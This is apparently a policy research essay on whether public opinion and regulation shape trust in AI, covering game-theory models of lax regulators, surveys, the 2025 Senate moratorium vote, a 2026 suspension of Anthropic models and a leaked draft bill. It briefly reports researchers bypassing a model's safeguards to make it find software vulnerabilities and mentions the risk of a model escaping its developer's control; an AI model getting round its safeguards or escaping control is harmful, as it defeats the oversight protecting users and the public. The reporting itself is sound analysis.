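- **Strictness.** The companies either publish their test results or also promise not to release a system that fails.
- **Checking.** Either the companies report on themselves or an outside evaluator reports on them without needing their permission.

All participants would then rate two laws, one requiring the testing that companies had promised and a stricter one letting an agency license developers. If voluntary measures work as the environmental studies together suggest, support for the licensing law should fall while support for compulsory testing holds steady or rises. Asking participants how dangerous they think AI is would also show whether the measures make AI seem safer or only make a new law seem unnecessary.

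If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers would need about 565 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference, or about 5,100 people for nine groups. Malhotra and colleagues found little sign that asking people for their opinion beforehand changed the results, so an AI study could also measure each person's views before and after and use fewer participants.

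A week later, the researchers could tell half of the participants that one company had withdrawn its promise. If their support for licensing returned only to its original level, breaking the promise would have undone the effect of making it. If support rose above that level, companies would take a political risk by making promises they could not keep.

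## Whether regulation makes people trust AI

Governments often defend AI rules as a way to make people trust AI and use it. The first article of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, for example, says the law is meant to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The preamble mentions "the need to build trust" and sets mandatory requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". In a 2020 white paper that informed the law, the European Commission named lack of trust as a main obstacle to wider use of AI.

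This reasoning assumes that rules make AI safer, that people notice, and that they then use it more. The second assumption is the hardest to meet, because few people can test an AI system themselves. Under the Act, a high-risk system carries the CE mark, which Europeans know from toys and kettles. But for most high-risk uses listed in the Act, the developer checks its own compliance and applies the mark itself. To judge how far to trust the mark, people therefore need to know how well the authorities police it. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet observe how people respond.

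### Why a regulator might stop doing its job

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model the relationship between users, developers and regulators with evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when people copy whoever is doing better. Each encounter involves one user, one developer and one regulator. The user decides whether to trust and use the AI system. The developer builds either a safe system or a cheaper, unsafe one. The regulator either makes and enforces rules or does nothing. Regulators in the model look after their own interests, as a private audit firm working for the government might.

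| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | Share of users who trust AI and use it | 1 |
| y | Share of developers who build safe systems | 0.5 |
| z | Share of regulators who do their job | varies |
| c_R | Regulator's cost of making rules and detecting unsafe systems | 1 |
| v | Regulator's cost of punishing an unsafe developer | 1 |
| b_R | Funding a regulator receives when a user adopts AI | 4 |
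| b_fo | Government's reward to a regulator for catching an unsafe developer | 0 |
| b_P | Developer's income when a user adopts its system | 4 |
| c_P | Developer's extra cost of making a system safe | 0.5 |
| u | Penalty for an unsafe developer | 1.5 |
| b_U | User's benefit from a safe system | 4 |
| ε | Fraction of that benefit left if the system is unsafe (negative if it does net harm) | varies |

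In the basic version, a regulator receives b_R whenever someone uses AI, whether or not it has done its job. Doing the job only adds costs. The regulator always pays c_R, and it also pays v when it punishes an unsafe developer whose system someone has adopted, which happens in a share x(1 − y) of encounters. Its gain from doing the job is therefore

−c_R − x(1 − y)v = −1 − (1 × 0.5 × 1) = −1.5.

Both terms reduce the payoff, so the gain is negative whatever the other players do. Regulators that do nothing get higher payoffs, so others copy them and oversight disappears.

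Developers then have no reason to be careful. A developer gains −c_P + uxz from building a safe system, because doing so avoids the penalty only if a user adopts the system and the regulator is working. With the values in the table, developers gain from building safely as long as more than a third of regulators do their job (0.5 ÷ 1.5). A harsher penalty would lower that threshold, but no penalty works once no regulators do their job (z = 0). If unsafe AI is still somewhat useful, everyone ends up using it. If it does net harm, people stop using AI altogether.

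The government could instead reward regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. A regulator's gain from enforcing the rules then becomes −c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v). In one of Alalawi and colleagues' examples, c_R is 0.5, b_fo exceeds v by 1.5, and everybody uses AI, so regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. As enforcement succeeds, regulators find fewer offenders and earn fewer rewards, so they stop enforcing. Developers then cut corners again, and the cycle repeats.

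Another solution is for users to look at the regulator's reputation first and use AI only if it is good. A regulator that does nothing now earns nothing, and its gain from doing the job becomes

−c_R + b_R x + (b_fo − v)x(1 − y) = −1 + 4 − 0.5 = +2.5.

The gain has risen by 4, which is the funding that a lazy regulator would lose. The rules, the penalty and the costs are the same as before. The gain is larger because the public now judges the regulator, so bad oversight loses it funding.

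This judgement has limits. In this version, x is the share of users who are willing to trust a well-regarded regulator, while the rest refuse AI regardless. With half of developers safe, the regulator gains only if x is above about 29 percent. A new agency would therefore have little reason to regulate well if the public had largely rejected AI. Expensive oversight also removes the incentive. If c_R were 5, the regulator's gain would be −1.5 even if every user judged correctly. Alalawi and colleagues find that when oversight is expensive, users who insist on good regulation may give up AI that would have benefited them even without it. They recommend building governments' own capacity to assess AI and subsidising organisations that can make regulation more effective.

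### When the public misjudges the regulator

The model assumes that everyone knows each regulator's true reputation. To see how much depends on this, suppose instead that every user is willing to trust a good regulator but can only sometimes tell whether a regulator is diligent or lazy.

If users judge a regulator correctly 90 percent of the time, a diligent regulator earns 0.9 × 3.5 − 1 = 2.15, and a lazy one earns 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 from users who mistake it for a diligent one. If users are right only 60 percent of the time, the diligent regulator earns 1.1 and the lazy one 1.6. The lazy regulator earns more whenever users' accuracy is below two-thirds. A regulator would then do better to spend its money on publicity than on inspections.

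Not every user has to pay attention, however. With the same figures, good oversight becomes worthwhile once 37.5 percent of users judge the regulator perfectly and the rest trust it blindly. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that journalists and academics could help by publicising what a regulator has found or missed.

The assumption that a regulator's funding depends on how much people use AI is more questionable. A public agency usually gets its budget from a legislature, so users who lose faith in it can punish it only indirectly, through politicians. Tying its budget to AI sales would give it the incentive in the model. But it would also give the agency an interest in the industry's growth, like the one the US Atomic Energy Commission had in nuclear power, and so a reason to hide bad test results. The incentive leads to honest oversight only if people find out about those results.

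### Language models as players

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had three copies of a language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, play the same game as user, developer and regulator. They described the payoffs to the models in words. Some games lasted one round and others ten.

In one-round games, the two models reacted in opposite ways to conditional trust, which lets users take the regulator's reputation into account. GPT-4o's users mostly refused AI without it. With it, they trusted more, and developers and regulators behaved better, even when regulation was expensive. Without conditional trust, Mistral's players mostly settled on trust, safety and enforcement. With it, users refused AI, developers built unsafe systems and regulators did nothing.

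The payoffs cannot fully explain Mistral's reaction. In the games where unsafe AI was still of some use, a user who trusted conditionally could never do worse than one who refused AI. The agents may have misread the payoffs or drawn on descriptions of regulators in their training data. Small changes in the instructions also affected trust. When Buscemi and colleagues gave one player a personality, such as cautious or lenient, the users played by GPT-4o mostly stopped trusting too.

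The account of the ten-round games is inconsistent. In the results section, Mistral's players mostly kept trusting and complying even with conditional trust, but according to the discussion, users of both models would not trust in that case. The experiment may be useful to anyone who plans to let AI agents advise on regulation, but it is poor evidence about how people would behave.

### Trusting and checking

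*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often, because someone who uses a chatbot every day can change how closely she watches it. In the paper's model, a user and a developer interact repeatedly, and each check reduces the user's payoff. Some users never check, some always check and leave after a bad experience, and some check closely at first and then only occasionally.

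In the main numerical example, a developer earns 4 from each round in which a user adopts its system, safety costs 0.5 per round, and the fine for an unsafe system is 0.1. A safe developer therefore makes 3.5 per round. An unsafe developer makes 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but averages 0.39 per round over ten rounds from a user who checks and leaves after the first. Safety is more profitable if more than about 11 percent of users check and the rest trust the system without checking.

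Users who never check whether a system is safe get the same safe product as those who do. As developers become safer, checking seems wasteful, fewer users do it, and developers can cut corners without being caught. Whether developers keep building safe systems depends on how much a check reduces the user's payoff. When the reduction is small, all developers end up building safe systems. When it is 0.5, an eighth of what a safe system is worth to the user, safety rises and falls in cycles. When it is 1, users eventually abandon AI and developers stop making it safe. In simulations where users learned from their own experience instead of copying others, developers kept building safe systems at somewhat larger reductions because a few users kept checking.

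A fine larger than the cost of safety changes the result, because developers then earn more by building safe systems even if nobody checks. But the model assumes that unsafe developers pay the fine, and Alalawi and colleagues show why regulators might not collect it. Even a large fine may not revive a market that has already collapsed. If unsafe AI does net harm and nobody uses AI, a developer has no sales to be fined for and still saves money by skipping safety.

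On this account, regulation could backfire if penalties are weak, by making people feel safe enough to stop checking. Regulation would work better if it also made checking easier, for example by requiring developers to publish independent test results that users can understand.

### Surveys of safeguards and trust

The largest survey on the subject found a strong link between trust in AI and belief in its safeguards. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the survey, which the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting network KPMG conducted with 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Seventy percent thought AI regulation was necessary, but only 43 percent thought current safeguards were adequate. People who considered the safeguards adequate tended to trust AI more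 (a correlation of 0.67) and to use it more (0.45).

The researchers then compared four possible sources of trust in a structural equation model, which estimates several connected regressions at once. Institutional factors had the largest coefficient, at 0.62, followed by expected benefits (0.23), knowledge of AI (0.11) and perceived risks (−0.08). Trust in turn predicted acceptance of AI (0.43).

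The institutional factor behind the coefficient of 0.62 combines the perceived adequacy of safeguards with confidence in governments, technology companies, other businesses, universities and healthcare institutions to use AI in the public's interest, so the coefficient does not measure the effect of law. One of the questions about safeguards is whether there are enough of them "to make me feel comfortable" with AI. Anyone who is comfortable with AI for other reasons is likely to agree, so the question partly measures the trust it is supposed to explain.

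Most respondents could not have been judging particular laws, because 83 percent did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. At least about 26 percent (43 − 17) therefore considered the safeguards adequate without knowing of any such rules. The respondents were much less informed than the public that keeps regulators honest in Alalawi and colleagues' model.

A general liking for AI could explain much of the pattern. Poortinga and Pidgeon made a similar argument about genetically modified food. Among people with high incomes, 69 percent found the safeguards adequate, against 28 percent of those with low incomes, although within each country both groups live under the same laws. People with high incomes were also much less likely to think regulation necessary.

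The survey offers a rough test of whether passing a law raises trust. Seventeen of the countries had also taken part in late 2022, before the EU adopted the AI Act. Five of them are EU members: Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and the Netherlands. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of safeguards fell by 0.12 points in these five countries and by 0.07 in the other twelve. Willingness to rely on AI fell by about 0.3 points in both groups. The Act had no visible effect on either measure, but its first bans did not apply until February 2025 and few people had heard of it. The comparison therefore mainly shows that adopting a law does not reassure people before it is enforced or widely known.

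Eighty-four percent of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws or policies governed its responsible use, and 74 percent said the same if an independent third party vouched for it. These questions encouraged agreement, and people do not always predict their own reactions well. KPMG, whose member firms advise companies on how to make their AI trusted, helped pay for the study, but the university ran the research independently.

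Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that people who trust institutions generally trust AI more. In Taiwan, for example, people with more confidence in government and companies were more accepting of AI. But nearly 60 percent of the studies were surveys and only 12 percent were survey experiments, so most could not establish whether trust in institutions causes trust in AI.

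### When protection causes worry

Experiments on how people react to precautions against mobile phone radiation suggest that protective measures can frighten them. In the early 2000s, many Europeans worried about radiation from phones and masts, although scientists had not shown it was harmful. Several governments took precautions, partly to calm the public. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether such precautions calm people.

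In the first experiment, 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria read that an international commission considered current radiation limits adequate. Three-quarters of the versions also mentioned one of three precautions. The commission recommended keeping exposure as low as possible, many communities wanted no masts near schools or hospitals, or Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend long periods. People who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who did not, although the difference for the commission's recommendation could be due to chance. The precautions accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in how threatened people felt.

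The second experiment, with 84 people, tested the idea of giving residents a say in where masts go. It did not significantly change how threatened people felt, but it reduced trust in the authorities' protection of public health by about half a standard deviation. A follow-up, *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* (Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues, 2006), again found that precautions could raise concern and did not raise trust, among 639 people at two Swiss universities.

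People may have taken the precautions as a sign of danger. The wording could also explain the results. The Austrian readers were told about a recommendation, demands from communities, and a stricter limit in another country. None of these protected them, and each implied that their own government was doing too little. A better test of the case for the AI Act would be to tell people about a rule that already covers them and an inspector who enforces it.

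The effect may also be smaller for AI, because most people have already heard warnings about it, whereas a precaution surprises someone who has never worried about her phone. Where a danger is real, feeling more threatened may simply mean being better informed. If rules keep people alert to the danger, people are also less likely to feel safe and stop supporting the rules.

### Whether more trust is the right goal

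The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has long objected to treating more trust as a goal in itself. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work, she argues that people should trust those who deserve it and no one else. They therefore need evidence about whether a particular person or institution is honest, competent and reliable in a particular task. Publishing more information does not help if they cannot assess it. On this view, asking people in general terms how much they trust AI reveals little, because their answers do not show whether the trust is well placed.

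Undeserved trust in AI already causes problems. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66 percent of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 percent had made mistakes in their work because of AI. A law that persuaded these employees to trust AI more without making it more reliable would harm them.

Defenders of regulation can reply, in line with Knowles and Richards, that nobody can check every AI system, just as airline passengers cannot inspect engines. Refusing to use AI can also be a mistake, as when a patient turns down a test that would have found her cancer. But O'Neill's principle covers both cases. Refusing a reliable test is misplaced distrust, and passengers who rely on the aviation authority still need some evidence that it does its job, which accident records provide. An AI regulator could publish how many systems it tested, how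 many it rejected, and which dangerous flaws it missed.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt criticise the AI Act itself for treating an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. Under Article 9, for example, the developer of a high-risk system must reduce its risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". But accepting a risk is different from trusting whoever creates it. Someone who needs the money may put up with an algorithm that assesses their benefit claim without trusting the algorithm or the office that uses it. Trust also comes in degrees and changes with experience, while a system either meets the legal requirements or does not. Laux and colleagues therefore doubt that the EU can produce trust by certifying systems, and warn that people may trust AI more or less than it deserves.

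The EU has a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. Every safety law involves deciding which risks are acceptable, including the laws on medicines and aircraft. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, so the first assessment is not final. One could also read the Act as promoting the use of systems that deserve trust, which is close to what O'Neill recommends.

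This answer is less convincing if governments measure success by how many people use AI. Suppose that before a law, 60 percent of people are willing to use a safe system and 40 percent an unsafe one. If a safety mark raises these figures to 80 and 60 percent, use grows, but people are no better at telling the two systems apart. If the figures instead become 70 and 10 percent, average willingness to use AI falls from 50 to 40 percent, yet the law does far more to protect people. Researchers could measure how well people distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones by showing them systems of known quality, with and without the regulator's verdict, and recording which ones they choose to use.

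## How public opinion has entered the making of AI law

A large majority for AI regulation leads to a law only if three other conditions are met. Enough voters must care about AI to vote against a politician who ignores them. The parties must disagree about AI regulation or compete to lead on it, because otherwise voters have no other party to switch to. The organised interests that oppose the law must also lose, even though they follow every draft and most voters don't follow any.

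Suppose 80 percent of voters want a safety law and 20 percent oppose it, but only 5 percent choose between candidates because of AI. If one candidate opposes the law and her rival backs it, she gets 1 percent of the total vote from that 5 percent and her rival gets 4 percent, leaving her 3 points behind. If industry-funded advertising gains her more than 3 points, opposing the law is still the safer choice. The deficit would be 6 points if 10 percent of voters decided on AI, and zero if both candidates opposed the law.

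In mid-2026, only 6 percent of American voters named AI among their two most important issues. In AP-NORC polling, respondents who said which party they trusted on AI split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans.

### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. A later version let states regulate AI only if they gave up federal money, including funds for broadband. Brown and O'Brien report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

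Opponents of the moratorium on AI regulation had polls to cite before the vote. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, the head of the children's advocacy group said that the American people "hate" the moratorium. The poll of 1,022 voters found 59 percent opposed and 25 percent in favour, according to Mahoning Matters, and Republicans opposed it by 50 to 31 percent. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, got a similar result from 763 voters in June. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reports that 55 percent were opposed, 18 percent in favour and 27 percent unsure. The question included no arguments for either side.

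Toscano and Bailey also write that Americans did not know about the provision when the House passed it. People who had never heard of it can't have been pressing Congress to drop it. Yet in November a summary by Bailey (2025), from the same institute, attributed the defeat to "serious popular backlash". The head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also said the vote reflected how unpopular the moratorium was, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The polls are good evidence that the moratorium was unpopular, but not that its unpopularity decided the vote.

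The timing suggests a narrower cause. Common Sense Media's head said that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) describes how Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed a shorter version with its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, then abandoned the deal and joined a Democrat, Maria Cantwell, in proposing the amendment to remove the moratorium. Public opinion cannot have changed in those hours. Once the measure was certain to fail, senators who had been willing to accept it had little reason to defend it on the record.

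Besides Blackburn, opponents of the moratorium included governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups, according to MacKenzie's *Landslide vote of 99 to 1 removes moratorium from budget bill*. Cantwell's office also released letters from hundreds of organisations and officials. Pressure from these groups defeated the moratorium, and public opinion probably helped by making it safe for senators to side with them.

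Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* reports that 57 percent of voters opposed the attempt and 19 percent supported it. Congress left the provision out, but in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Because the order did not need a vote in Congress, opponents could not block it by persuading senators.

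The states used their freedom cautiously. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar. Neither law creates the licensing agency or the general power to block releases that many Americans say they want. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further, requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. The leading companies disagree about it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

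### The government takes a model off the market

In June 2026 the US government stopped people from using an advanced AI system, a step that pollsters had until then only asked about. The sequence of events is clear from two statements by Anthropic and letters by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that reporters obtained.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an order asking companies to let the government review new models before release. The review is voluntary, and the government gets no power of approval. |
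| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. |
| 12 June | Lutnick requires a licence to share either model with any foreign country or foreign national. Anthropic cannot check users' nationality in real time, so it shuts both models off for everyone. |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. |
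| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the licence requirement, and Fable 5 returns the next day. |

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the flaws as minor and said Lutnick's letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The letter did give a general reason. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models.

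They also disagreed about what led to the order. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem, but a person briefed on the conversations denied it. *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models, although the Commerce Department's tests of Fable 5 had found no significant concerns. Anthropic's account of the risk is self-interested, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter.

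Lutnick claimed authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Others doubted that the power applied, because customers use a model remotely and nobody exports it. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that, without broader safety rules, private one-off directives may be the only tool the department has.

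The order was weak by Beetham's first test of legitimacy, which is that power should follow established rules. Anthropic made a similar complaint. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe systems, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Neither Anthropic in its statements nor Lutnick in the published extracts from his letters appealed to public opinion. Verasight polled people while Fable 5 was offline, and 53 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans said the government should have the final say in disputes over safety. The Democrats' answer suggests that many people judge the office separately from the person who holds it, even during a real dispute. However, most respondents did not know enough about this dispute to say whom they trusted, and Verasight did not ask whether the order was right. Most people also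 had other chatbots to use, so the poll measured support for the principle more than willingness to accept a loss.

The dispute ended in a negotiated agreement, not a law. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless requests. It promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the agreement a "fragile truce". Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all developers, so its own draft bill, leaked four months later, was more surprising.

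### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such risks within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

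*Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) adds that under the draft bill, a federal judge rather than an agency would decide whether to halt a model. It would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, the subjects of the California and New York laws.

Safety advocates objected strongly. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. He also warns that passing it could forestall stronger regulation. In the June dispute, Lutnick stopped Fable 5 with a letter, whereas the draft would have required the government to show a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. If Anthropic was right about the flaws, the government would have failed to show this. People worried about arbitrary government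 would welcome that requirement, but those worried about AI would reply that proof of an imminent catastrophe may arrive too late.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that lawmakers had wanted to see Anthropic's proposals as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company would like to become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it. Within days, Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

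The pressure came from a small group of specialists, and national polls would have been little help to them. Large majorities support independent review and a government power to block risky systems, but Anthropic could truthfully say that its draft contained a version of both. A poll that doesn't specify how strict the standard is, who pays the evaluators or who decides can be cited in support of a strong bill or a weak one. Senators had already faced this difficulty. Gold (2026) reports in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that they were divided in September over how far a law should go.

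### The midterms of November 2026

On 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, the University of Southern California (USC) published a survey of 2,980 Americans. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that 76 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans. When it came to developing data centres, 71 percent did not trust large technology companies at all to act in society's interest, and 59 percent said the same of the national government. The USC researchers call distrust of the companies a key predictor of wanting regulation, but their summary gives no figure for how strong the link is.

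Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Estimates of how much AI contributed depend on what pollsters asked. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal in which AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. But in an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor. Both results can be true, because a voter can call many issues major factors but has to rank them when asked what decided her vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports both patterns in the network's own exit poll, where data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

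Politicians and campaigners drew firmer conclusions. Trahan (2026), a Democratic member of Congress and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, reads the result as support for AI guardrails in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted 136 races for federal office or state governor with advertisements about holding the industry to account in *The AI Election* (2026). It had found only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. This is good evidence that Democrats had begun to compete on the issue. But most of the advertisements linked the industry to living costs or corruption, so a vote for these candidates wasn't necessarily a vote for safety testing.

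Hashim, who edits the AI policy publication Transformer, judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and that the industry's campaign groups did badly. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly disagrees and attributes some of the Democrats' success to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

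The largest industry network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a federal law that overrides state laws. It lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). A rival network, Public First, which received $40 million from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The Democrats it backed won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Party seems to have mattered far more to voters than AI safety, since those Republicans should have done better if voters had been choosing on safety.

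Gage counts $44.4 million in spending by groups that favour safeguards or oppose the industry's influence, and $27.9 million by industry groups, so this was not simply a popular movement overcoming industry money. Nor did the larger sum guarantee success. In June, Public First spent about $15 million to support Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and he lost. But the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, so the industry gained little from his defeat.

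Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when it went to press had records in favour of accelerating AI. It does not give the share among Republicans who kept their seats. If nearly all of them had similar records, the figure is not evidence that voters punished candidates for supporting AI.

Voters had the clearest effect where they could decide directly. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, with voters approving 27 that restricted or opposed construction and rejecting 13 that would have helped it. These voters faced a visible local drawback and did not need legislators to act for them, whereas a law on testing advanced AI addresses no such drawback and needs legislators to pass it.

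The election may still lead to such a law. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful systems, partly because members now have less reason to fear the industry's money. Legislators can react to the defeat of industry candidates even if those candidates lost for other reasons. Hashim's early estimate gives Democrats 56 senators and up to 261 representatives, so they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives to override him.

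### Delay in the European Union and Britain

The EU postponed rules that it had defended as a way to build public trust. Developers of many high-risk systems were due to comply with the AI Act from August 2026. A week before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and moved the deadline to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

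When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that simpler rules would help European firms compete. More than 40 companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. Civil-society groups objected that the changes weakened fundamental rights. The survey evidence was more in line with the critics' position, since Germans clearly preferred safety over innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. But participants were not asked whether to enforce a rule before its standards exist, and a person who puts safety first could reasonably oppose doing so.

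From December 2026, the amendment also bans apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people. The harm is easy to understand, and few established companies want to defend such apps. The high-risk duties are complicated, and expensive for many firms. Most people in Gillespie and colleagues' survey did not know of any AI rules in their country, so a government can postpone duties like these without most voters noticing.

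Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI systems in its 2024 manifesto, but the government has yet to pass them. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. The Ada Lovelace Institute used its polling on independent regulation to argue against the delay, but ministers still did not act. They had to weigh public support against the risk of a dispute with an ally and lost investment.

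### Whether legislators should follow the public

One reason for critics of regulation to resist the polls is that most people know little about advanced AI. Brent Buchanan, the founder of Cygnal, said that some members of his focus groups wondered whether data centres would expand surveillance, and that explaining what the buildings do persuaded few of them. Laws based on such worries could burden useful services without making anyone safer.

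Ignorance does not explain the demand for regulation, however. In the USC survey, 73 percent of people who use AI every day thought the government was doing too little, as did 76 percent of those who never use it. Lundgren and Tallberg found slightly more support among people who knew more facts about AI. Using a chatbot does not teach anyone how to test for dangerous abilities, so the public is still a poor guide to the details of regulation. But voters can decide how much risk they will accept and leave the tests to specialists. Officials can also misjudge technical questions, and the cybersecurity experts believed officials had done so in June.

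Another objection, made by Leading the Future, is that strict rules could let China overtake the United States. A country that fell behind might lose its influence over how others use AI. The strength of this objection depends on how much each rule would slow companies down. A two-week test before release would delay a company much less than a ban on larger models. The June shutdown is a rough comparison. Bove writes that competition among the leading models was back where it had been once Fable 5 returned. But a single 18-day interruption is weak evidence about the effect of repeated delays.

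Fear of China can also be a reason for regulation. Lutnick restricted the models because he thought foreign militaries might use them, and better tests before release could reduce that risk. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, pointed out that the policy was inconsistent. The government allowed AI chip exports to China while barring Canadians with permanent residence in the United States from using leading American models.

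The third objection is that large companies exaggerate the danger so that Congress will pass rules only they can afford. An annual evaluation costing $5 million would be trivial for a company worth nearly $1 trillion, such as Anthropic, but could ruin a start-up. If the objection is right, public fear would help the companies that people distrust. Verasight found that many Americans already suspect something like this, and Anthropic's funding of Public First gives them a reason to.

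Legislators can reduce this danger by exempting small developers, as California did by aiming its main duties at the largest ones. The companies' behaviour also fits the theory poorly. OpenAI's president and his wife are among the biggest donors to the campaign for light rules, and the leading developers are split over the Massachusetts proposal. Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft for demanding too little. The more immediate risk may be that a company uses public demand for regulation to win a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws.

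### Whether opinion changes the outcome

Legislators and campaigners often cite public opinion after a decision to claim that the public supported it. Trahan did this after the midterms, and the Institute for Family Studies did it after the Senate vote. But the institute had also published its poll before that vote, so senators could have treated it as a warning.

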